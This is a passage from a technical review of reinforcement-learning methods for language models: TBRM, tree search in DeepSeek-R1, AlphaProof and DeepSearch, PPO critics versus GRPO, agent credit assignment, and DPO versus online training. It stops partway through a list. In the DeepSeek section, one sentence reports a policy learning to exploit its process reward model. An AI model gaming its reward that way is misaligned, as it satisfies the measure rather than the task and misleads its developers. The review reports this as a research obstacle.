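Yuan and colleagues also prove that TBRM can find a near-optimal policy from another policy's rollouts. The guarantee requires that the model can represent the optimal Q-values, and it weakens as the two policies' distributions over states and actions become more different. Requiring these distributions to be similar is much milder in many environments than requiring similar probabilities for entire rollouts, but it is only slightly milder for text, because the last state contains nearly the whole answer. Old answers that the current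 policy would almost never write can therefore make the guarantee very weak.

### When Q-learning is a policy gradient

The distinction between policy-gradient methods and value learning is less sharp than their names suggest. In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) studied Q-learning with a KL penalty. They proved that if the actions come from the current policy, the gradient of the Q-learning loss is the sum of a policy gradient and a term that trains a value estimate to predict the penalised reward. Actor-critic methods make the same kind of update.

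The same algebra applies to TBRM. Let δ be the expression inside the brackets of its loss and J the expected reward minus the KL penalty. For a given prompt, with answers sampled from the current policy, the average gradient satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_\theta L = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla_\theta J + \mathbb{E}[\delta]\,\nabla_\theta V_\theta(x).$$

Gradient descent on the first term is REINFORCE with a KL penalty. The second term adjusts V, which acts as the baseline.

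In the experiments, TBRM trained on answers that the current policy had just written, which is the case the equivalence covers. Its results are therefore evidence more for a particular combination of baseline, penalty and learning rate than for value learning as an alternative to policy gradients. They also don't test the main advantages that supporters claim for value learning. The runs didn't reuse old data, the loss doesn't pass values between rollouts, and each update multiplies the log-probability gradient of every token after the first by the same number, much as RLOO does.

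Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms most similar to TBRM include one from the report on Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model. That algorithm estimates V from several answers to the same prompt instead of from the logits.

Schulman and colleagues also tested the equivalence on Atari games, where they built a Q-learning method that closely matched the learning of A3C, an actor-critic algorithm. They suggest that the equivalence partly explains why Q-learning can work even when its value estimates are very inaccurate. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) gives a shorter derivation from the duality between entropy and the softmax function. Its proof is rigorous for bandit problems, which include single-turn text treated as one action, and heuristic for longer decision processes.

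The equivalence fails when the data comes from a different policy, and it doesn't cover Q-learning with a hard maximum. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much old data to reuse and how much to rely on estimates of future reward. The second question also applies to policy-gradient methods with a critic.

### Tree search and DeepSeek's failed attempts

Exact, resettable dynamics should also make text suitable for planning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses Monte Carlo tree search to plan its moves. The search repeatedly selects a promising branch, extends it, evaluates the new position and updates the scores of the moves that led there. A standard rule for selecting a branch, called UCT, picks the one with the highest value of

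$$\bar{q} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}},$$

where q̄ is the branch's average reward, N is the number of visits to it, and c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose c = 1 and the search has visited the parent 100 times. A branch with an average of 0.6 over 50 visits scores 0.90, while one with an average of 0.2 over 5 visits scores 1.16. The search tries the second branch next because it knows so little about it.

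AlphaZero then trains its network to imitate the moves the search selected and to predict who won. The improved network guides the next round of search, which produces better games to learn from.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a failed attempt by DeepSeek's researchers to copy this cycle while developing R1. They prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags so that the search could choose among them. A pretrained value model guided the search. The researchers trained the policy and the value model on the answers the search found, then repeated the process.

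The researchers say search didn't scale partly because text has far more possible continuations than chess. A chess game with 35 legal moves on each of 80 turns can go about 10^123 ways, while a 1,000-token answer with 16 plausible tokens at each step can go about 10^1204 ways. The researchers limited how far the search could extend each node, but the model could then get stuck in local optima.

The other reason was that the value model, which guides every step of the search, was hard to train. It had to learn accurate values for partial answers, which is difficult partly because a reasoning model may later revise or contradict what it has written. This is probably the more important obstacle, because Go also has far too many possible games to enumerate. AlphaGo could still keep improving its value model, which DeepSeek could not do for text.

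DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step, sometimes along with the final answer. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. Automatic labels could be poor, and human labelling was too slow to scale. The policy also learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining that model took more compute and complicated training.

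The paper gives no measurements for either attempt, and the researchers caution that their failures don't rule out the methods. They found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, and tree search with a pretrained value model useful for generating them. But they could not make the policy improve repeatedly through its own searches.

R1 may also have less need for an external search. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the model learning to check its work, backtrack and try other approaches within a single answer. An ordinary rollout can therefore contain a kind of search, which GRPO can reward without a tree or a value model. Outside help can still improve results. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in single attempts, and 86.7% when researchers took the most common answer from several attempts.

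### AlphaProof and exact checks on each step

Formal mathematics removes several of the difficulties DeepSeek encountered. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each step is a command called a tactic. Lean either rejects the tactic or applies it and returns the goals that remain to be proved. When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

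This gives the search a clear definition of a step and an exact test of whether it is valid, with no learned reward model to exploit. Different sequences of tactics can also lead to the same remaining goals. A proof of those goals then completes both attempts, so rollouts can be joined in formal proofs, which is difficult in ordinary text. Lean doesn't measure whether a valid step is useful, so the search still needs a way to estimate which of many legal steps brings it closer to a proof.

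According to *Reasoning · Reinforcement Learning · Data*, a digest from DAIR.AI, AlphaProof combines a 3-billion-parameter network with a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's. Its developers used a Gemini-based system to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. The system translated 60% of representative Olympiad problems successfully at the first attempt. A mistranslated problem can still produce a correct reward, because Lean checks the proof against the formal statement it receives.

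AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* equates their combined score, four of six problems, to a silver medal. AlphaProof's result is strong evidence that AlphaZero-style training can work with a language-like action space when a program checks each step. It doesn't show that search was necessary, or that the method would work for reasoning in ordinary language.

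### Search that uses only an answer checker

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train with tree search in ordinary language without a learned value model. The policy proposes several next steps from a partial solution and keeps extending the tree until it reaches final answers. An answer checker gives +1 to a correct answer and −1 to a wrong or incomplete one. The method then passes these scores back to earlier steps, with more weight for steps closer to the end. If no answer is correct, the method uses the wrong answer the policy was most confident in, so that training can correct the error.

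The policy update is still a form of GRPO, but it computes an advantage for each step instead of one for the whole answer. A step's advantage is its score minus the average reward of the tree's final answers. To limit computation, Wu and colleagues search only on problems that the model solves in fewer than about a quarter of attempts, and they store correct solutions for reuse.

The experiment compared DeepSearch with further ordinary training, both starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

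| Further training | Steps | GPU-hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70 |
| DAPO | 325 | 326 | 61.78 |
| DAPO with a KL penalty | 785 | 789 | 62.08 |
| DAPO with a KL penalty | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02 |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95 |

With about the same compute, search added 1.25 points and ordinary training added 0.08. The gain from search is small, but it came after ordinary training had almost stopped helping. Search should be most useful at that stage, because direct sampling rarely finds new solutions to the remaining problems.

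Accuracy depended on the details of the search. A basic version lowered it to 60.27, below the starting model. A better rule for passing scores back raised it to 61.38, and giving each step its own score added about half a point, bringing it to 61.85. Changes to the normalisation raised it to 62.32. The last gain came from comparing all the unexplored branches in the tree at once, instead of working down from the root as UCT does. Judging by the average rewards on 1,200 very hard problems, this change roughly doubled the share of correct solutions, from 9% to 18%. Building a single tree still took about 18 minutes.

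DeepSearch shows that tree search can improve training without the value model that DeepSeek found hard to train. But this evidence comes from one small model, with a penalty for answers longer than 4,096 tokens. A much longer answer would need either more branches or longer steps, and a score based on the final answer would be a weaker measure of any one branch or step.

Two papers from late 2026 apply value learning within policy-gradient training. *TPPO* changes how PPO's critic represents the probability of success as an answer gets longer, and *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* gives a critic other scored answers to the same prompt.

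## When a critic is worth its cost

Both of these methods try to improve the critic, which most developers of open models no longer train. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, date the change to DeepSeek-R1 and say developers usually drop the critic to save memory, simplify the code and avoid unreliable value estimates. But GRPO, which has no critic, gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a critic that could tell good steps from bad ones should let the policy learn more from each rollout.

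### Memory and poor value estimates

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that a critic for a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB of GPU memory for its weights and optimiser. This doubles the memory needed for training.

The VinePPO paper measured how accurate the critic was by taking partial solutions to competition mathematics problems and having the policy finish each one 256 times. The share of correct answers gave a nearly exact value to compare with the critic's prediction. With DeepSeekMath 7B, the share of predictions within 0.05 of that value started low and rose to only about 65%. Another test sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20% expected by chance.

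Explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's quality, did not reveal this problem. It is the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for, and here it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can score this well just by separating easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 at every step of the easy problems and 0.05 at every step of the hard ones has an explained variance of 0.81, even though its predictions don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. The mean reward of a group of answers to the same problem provides much the same information without a second network.

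Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the critic with extra sampling. After each reasoning step, their method, VinePPO, samples nine continuations of the partial solution and uses their average reward as its value. VinePPO keeps PPO's other settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of better value estimates. The 7-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 times fewer updates and in 1.5 times less time, even though each update took up to twice as long. The 1.1-billion-parameter model needed 9 times fewer updates and 3 times less time.

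Better credit assignment therefore helped, and the learned critic had held PPO back. But sampling continuations at every step takes a lot of compute when answers are long. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Bringing Value Models Back* that for answers averaging about 2,000 tokens, VinePPO would need nearly eight times as much compute as GRPO, even with only four continuations per step.

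### Why PPO collapses on long answers

PPO with its usual settings can fail completely on long reasoning. When Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, the model's answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. Their paper, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traces the collapse to two practices carried over from earlier work.

Initialising the critic from a reward model can bias the advantage estimates. A reward model is trained to score finished answers, so it tends to give an unfinished answer a low score that rises as the answer nears completion. When it is used as the critic, generalised advantage estimation credits each rise to the latest token. This inflates the advantages of early tokens the most, and the policy learns to write shorter answers.

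The other was using λ = 0.95 to calculate the critic's training targets. On a long answer, the critic then learns the values of early tokens almost entirely from its own predictions, which are wrong at the start of training.

VC-PPO changes both practices. It first trains the critic on answers from the frozen starting policy until its predictions are accurate. During reinforcement learning, the critic uses λ = 1, so that it learns from actual outcomes, while the policy keeps a lower λ. With an 8,000-token context, PPO scored 5.6% on AIME competition problems, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With 16,000 tokens, GRPO scored 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%.

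The best λ for the policy was 0.99. Setting λ to 1 lowered the 8,000-token score to 29.4%, although Ahmadian and colleagues had found that 1 worked best for much shorter answers. A long answer contains more randomness after each token, so relying partly on the critic can help if the critic is reasonably accurate.

VAPO, a 2025 method from some of the same researchers, adjusts λ to the length of the answer, H:

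$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

With α = 0.5 and a 10,000-token answer, λ is 0.9998. The actual outcome then has a weight of about 14% in the first token's advantage, and this weight is nearly the same for any long answer. With a fixed λ of 0.95, the weight would be practically zero.

### How batch size changes the comparison

VC-PPO and VAPO show that a critic can work on long answers, but comparisons of methods with and without a critic usually cover a single batch size. Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, varied the batch size over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective, so the methods differed mainly in how they estimated advantages.

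Their analysis looks at the direction of the gradient, because common optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore its length. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when an estimate points in exactly the direction of the true gradient and 0 when the two are at right angles. For a batch of B rollouts, the expected similarity is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

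The alignment c is the cosine similarity between the true gradient and the estimator's average over infinitely many rollouts. A biased critic lowers c. GRPO without division by the standard deviation has an alignment of 1, because subtracting the group mean shrinks the average gradient without changing its direction. The noise scale ν is the variance of the estimate from a single rollout, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. Averaging over B rollouts reduces the noise scale to ν/B. The remaining noise lengthens the estimate by a factor of about √(1 + ν/B) but adds no progress in the right direction, so this factor appears in the denominator.

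A larger batch therefore reduces noise but can't correct bias. If PPO has less noise and GRPO has better alignment, PPO can lead at small batch sizes and GRPO at large ones. Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which they cross. If k is the squared ratio of the alignments, (c_GRPO / c_PPO)², the crossover is at

$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - k\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{k - 1}.$$

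As an invented example, suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000, while a PPO run that relies heavily on its critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 400. Then k is 1.5625, and the crossover is at (2,000 − 625) / 0.5625, or about 2,400 rollouts. If PPO relies less on its critic, with c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000, the crossover moves to about 8,300. The table gives the expected cosine similarity for these values.

| Rollouts per update | PPO, heavy reliance on critic | PPO, light reliance on critic | GRPO |
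|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 512 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2,048 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 8,192 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 32,768 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Wei and colleagues tested the formula on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. They measured c and ν at one large batch size and used them to predict the similarity at smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.015 for Pendulum and 0.003 for HalfCheetah.

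They also found that noise increases with episode length. From 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. Longer tasks should therefore need larger batches before GRPO catches up with PPO. In Pendulum, GRPO overtook the PPO runs that relied most on the critic at 4 rollouts per update for 5-action episodes, 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200 actions. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO runs that relied less on the critic still led at 65,536. This helps explain why de Oliveira and colleagues found PPO so much better on long control tasks.

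### PPO and GRPO on language tasks

For mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems. For longer tasks, they trained Qwen3.5-4B to complete jobs in a computer terminal, which took 26 to 30 turns on average. The reward came from hidden tests on the computer's final state. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks. PPO used VAPO's length-adjusted λ. A larger α means less reliance on the critic.

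| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

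PPO led at small batch sizes, by up to 5.9 points on the terminal tasks, but all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048 rollouts. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the PPO runs that relied most on the critic and tied with the others.

A critic may help even without bootstrapping. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, performed almost the same as PPO with α = 1.5. PPO also needs only one rollout per task, so with 128 rollouts per update it could learn from 128 different terminal tasks. GRPO used 16 rollouts per task and covered only eight. Gradient measurements on mathematics tasks suggest that a different group size would have made little difference to GRPO, but Wei and colleagues did not repeat the measurements on terminal tasks.

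A critic saved compute only when the batch was small. PPO with 128 rollouts per update scored about the same on terminal tasks as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. The PPO figure leaves out about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. Even with all of those hours added, PPO would use less than half as much compute as GRPO. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

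The terminal results are the most relevant to current agent training, but they come from one training run per setting. The reported standard errors measure variation between repeated evaluations, not between training runs. Every terminal run also had 200 updates, so GRPO with 512 rollouts per update generated four times as many rollouts as PPO with 128. Wei and colleagues did not test whether GRPO could have reached the same score with less compute by using the smaller batch for more updates.

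The critics also received information that may not always be available, namely the reference solution in mathematics and the hidden tests and target state in terminal tasks. This doesn't bias the policy gradient, because the information doesn't depend on which action the policy samples. In mathematics, critics without the extra information produced policies that were almost as good, but Wei and colleagues did not run this comparison on terminal tasks.

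These results suggest why large developers can do without a critic. MiMo-V2.6's updates, for example, use about 12 times as many rollouts as the batch size at which the methods tied on terminal tasks. But that batch size could be higher for longer tasks, and batches as large as MiMo-V2.6's may require too much compute. For the machine-learning task discussed earlier, a batch that large would need about 500,000 GPU-hours of experiments, compared with about 2,600 for a batch of 128 rollouts. A critic is most likely to be worth using for tasks like this, if it can learn accurate values from so few rollouts.

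### A critic that reasons before it predicts

Shan and colleagues argue that ordinary critics are inaccurate partly because they must predict a value in one pass through the network. Judging a half-finished proof may take many steps of reasoning, but a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. They cite a theoretical result that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some decision problems have value functions that no such network can represent. This worst-case result doesn't show that ordinary mathematics problems have such value functions.

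Their experiments give more direct evidence. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed 8-billion-parameter policy would succeed from a partial solution. Larger critics were not reliably more accurate, and the results varied widely between random seeds.

Their alternative, GenAC (Generative Actor-Critic), uses as its critic a language model that writes out its reasoning and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. The critic's prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate. Reinforcement learning trains the critic with a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where r is the actual outcome and v is the rating converted to a number between 0 and 1. The average reward is highest when v equals the true probability of success.

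These critics improved with size. When choosing the best of eight possible next steps, an 8-billion-parameter critic was right 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance. General ability was not enough to make a good critic. GPT-5, prompted to give the same ratings without special training, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Shan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 lacking information about the policy. A strong model can correctly judge that a problem is solvable and still mispredict whether a particular weaker model will solve it.

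The final policy improved only modestly. Across six mathematics benchmarks, GenAC averaged 51.9%, VC-PPO 50.4%, GRPO 50.2% and RLOO 49.9%. Two more VC-PPO runs scored 50.9% and 51.2%, so GenAC, which was run only once, beat the best VC-PPO run by just 0.7 points. Shan and colleagues estimate that GenAC used about 4.5 times as much compute as GRPO. They say that rating fewer points in each answer would substantially reduce the compute needed, but they did not test how this would affect accuracy.

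All of these methods used 1,024 rollouts per update. Wei and colleagues found that GRPO had already caught up with ordinary critics in mathematics at that batch size, which fits the small difference between GRPO and VC-PPO here. A reasoning critic might help more with smaller batches or longer tasks, but Shan and colleagues have not tested either.

### Credit in long agent tasks

Assigning credit is harder when an agent acts over many turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. GRPO computes a single advantage per rollout, so dozens of separate decisions in such a task all receive the same one.

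VinePPO's solution is also harder to apply to agents. It samples continuations from the middle of a rollout, which in a mathematics problem only requires resubmitting the text so far. But resubmitting the text doesn't restore files an agent has deleted or a website it has changed, so the method needs a saved copy of the whole environment, and some environments can't be copied.

An ordinary critic becomes less reliable in these tasks too. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested PPO's critic on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They sampled several actions from the same point, played the task out several times after each, and checked whether the critic ranked the actions correctly. The critic was less accurate further from the end of the task, and close to chance for the earliest decisions.

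SCALE (Success-Calibrated Advantage Learning and Estimation) gives the critic a second output that predicts the probability of completing the task. An action that raises this probability from 0.4 to 0.6 gets a credit of 0.2, plus a share of later changes. SCALE adds this credit to PPO's usual advantage, weighted by how reliable the predictions are in the current batch. If 40% of the tasks in a batch succeed, always predicting 0.4 gives a mean squared error of 0.24. A predictor with half that error, 0.12, gets a factor of 0.5. SCALE multiplies this factor by the predictor's explained variance, so a predictor that is no better than a constant has no influence.

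GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) assigns credit to steps without a critic. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* describes how GiGPO finds points where the agent receives an identical observation in different rollouts of the same task, then compares the rewards that follow. Suppose two rollouts reach the same page of search results. One opens the first product and eventually succeeds, while the other opens the second and fails. GiGPO gives the first choice a positive step-level advantage and the second a negative one, then adds each to the GRPO advantage for its whole rollout.

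Liu and colleagues report the following success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. ScienceWorld is a text game about science experiments, and BEACON is a critic-free method that uses milestones within a task.

| Method | Basis for step-level credit | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 80.4 | 24.0 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | None | 77.6 | 49.1 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | Repeated observations | 90.8 | 53.4 | 72.8 |
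| BEACON | Milestones | 94.5 | 64.3 | 79.7 |
| SCALE | Critic that also predicts success | 97.4 | 66.5 | 83.8 |

Plain PPO was slightly ahead of GRPO on two tasks and far behind on ScienceWorld. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it trailed GRPO on all three. A critic alone was clearly not enough to beat GRPO consistently. Methods that assigned credit to steps by other means did nearly as well as SCALE.

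Two details make SCALE's advantage harder to interpret. The GRPO scores it is compared with on ALFWorld and WebShop are identical to those in an earlier paper on GiGPO, so Liu and colleagues may have copied them instead of running GRPO again. They also tested SCALE without the output that predicts success, using Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks. PPO scored 36.3% and 26.7%, this version scored 43.3% and 39.9%, and full SCALE scored 51.8% and 49.1%. About half of the improvement over PPO must come from something other than predicting success.

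GiGPO's main weakness is that it needs observations to repeat. They often do in a text game with a few rooms, but rarely in open-ended programming, where each agent soon produces different files and error messages. Identical observations can also follow different histories. For example, an agent that finds an empty drawer may or may not already have the object it needs.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that combining credit for the whole rollout with step-level credit works better than using either alone. On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whole-rollout credit alone gave a success rate of 85.9%, and step-level credit alone gave 84.6%. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%. A mixture that gave step-level credit more weight when the model's response was more surprising reached 96.9%, but assigning the same weights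 to steps at random lowered this to 88.5%. Each setting had only one trained model, though the differences are large. The method adds almost no computation, so where observations do repeat, a critic may add little beyond it.

Rollouts of the same task can't be compared when an agent can attempt each task only once, as when it learns from live requests. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for this case, SAO, which uses one rollout per prompt and takes its baseline from a critic. The design also reduces staleness, probably because a finished rollout no longer has to wait for the rest of its group. SAO trains on 128 rollouts per update. That was the smallest batch size in the terminal experiments of Wei and colleagues, where a critic helped, so SAO's results may not carry over to training with thousands of rollouts per update.

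## Offline preference training, filtered imitation and distillation as alternatives

PPO and GRPO spend most of their compute generating rollouts. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids this by training on a fixed set of comparisons between answers, with no separate reward model, critic or rollouts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that it matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, noted that by early 2024 DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks, although the developers of ChatGPT and Claude used PPO.

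### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, this time with its normalising constant written out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Z(x) is the infeasible sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and solve for the reward:

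$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Putting the trained policy in place of π* gives a loss that needs only the probabilities of the two answers:

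$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

Here h_w is the log-ratio for the preferred answer and h_l is the log-ratio for the rejected one. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. At β = 0.1, a prediction of 90% requires the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one to rise by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. If each answer has 200 tokens, changing every token's probability by only about 6% is enough.

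Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, points out that this is a REINFORCE update with rewards of +1 and −1, multiplied by that weight. The important difference is that REINFORCE uses answers the policy has just generated, while DPO's answers may come from people or other models.

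The DPO loss also doesn't fully determine where the probability taken from rejected answers should go. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The reference model never writes the third, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first beats the second. The loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero, even if the policy gives the first answer 10% and the third 90%. PPO cannot reach this policy because its KL penalty applies to the answers the policy actually writes. Real language models give every text some probability, so the problem is less extreme in practice, but it is still present.

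### Comparisons of DPO and PPO from 2024

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue and on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. Their iterative version of DPO builds new pairs from the model's own answers. The table gives the percentage of programming problems solved by CodeLlama-34B. On APPS, the model had five attempts per problem. For each CodeContests problem, it wrote 1,000 programs, used the public tests to choose ten, and submitted those to hidden tests.

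| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO | – | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

After one pass of ordinary DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset, the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO also did worse than no preference training, although its labels came from test cases and were almost perfectly accurate. On APPS, some of the preferred programs for iterative DPO still came from the dataset, because the model often failed to write a correct one.

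PPO needed careful tuning to get these results. With small batches and no normalisation of advantages, the PPO-trained model solved 7.7% of CodeContests problems when all 1,000 programs counted, down from 12.0% before training. On the 7-billion-parameter model, even tuned PPO did not improve on supervised fine-tuning. The gap between PPO and DPO was also much smaller in dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

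In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a small advantage for PPO on more general tasks. They used both methods to train a 13-billion-parameter model on the same five preference datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. The safety lead came entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, on which DPO had made the model much less safe. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

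These results explain why DPO remained attractive for general chat models, where accepting a score less than a point lower could save a great deal of compute and engineering. They also suggest why DPO did not become the main method for training reasoning models, since it failed worst on problems with a correct answer that the model had to find for itself.

### Why training on fresh samples works better

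PPO's advantage in RLHF is puzzling, because its reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy and colleagues point out that fitting a reward model can only lose information about people's preferences, and that sampling more answers from the policy cannot add any. They prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policies if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and optimisation is exact, regardless of how much of the answer space the data cover.

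They then compared offline and online training with the same loss. Their online version samples 25 summaries per prompt, ranks them with a reward model, and runs DPO on the best and worst. The reward model starts from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and learns from the same human comparisons that offline DPO uses. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human ones.

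| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online training did better than offline training even with the same number of gradient steps. It used no PPO, clipping or critic, so the result supports scoring the model's own answers rather than any particular update rule.

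Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap before proposing their own. One is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. But the online and offline versions used the same regularisation, and adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO had not closed the gap in earlier work. They also tested whether extra samples make optimisation easier even if they contain no new information. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training raised the win rates by only about half a point.

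A third possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. Swamy and colleagues tested this by replacing the human comparisons with a narrower set, in which GPT-4o judged summaries from a single model. If the explanation were right, the gap between online and offline training should have shrunk, but online training still raised the offline model's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

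They could not rule out that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Reward models did so in their tests, but they also predicted preferences better on familiar answers. They gave held-out human choices a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for the reward implied by a DPO policy of the same size. The reward models' better generalisation therefore still needed an explanation.

The favoured explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging whether an answer is good is simpler than writing a good one. A network can learn a simple judging rule from fewer examples than it would need to learn a complicated writing policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for such simple rules, while DPO searches all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well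 as a reward model the same size as the policy.

If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** Such short answers leave little to plan, and online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
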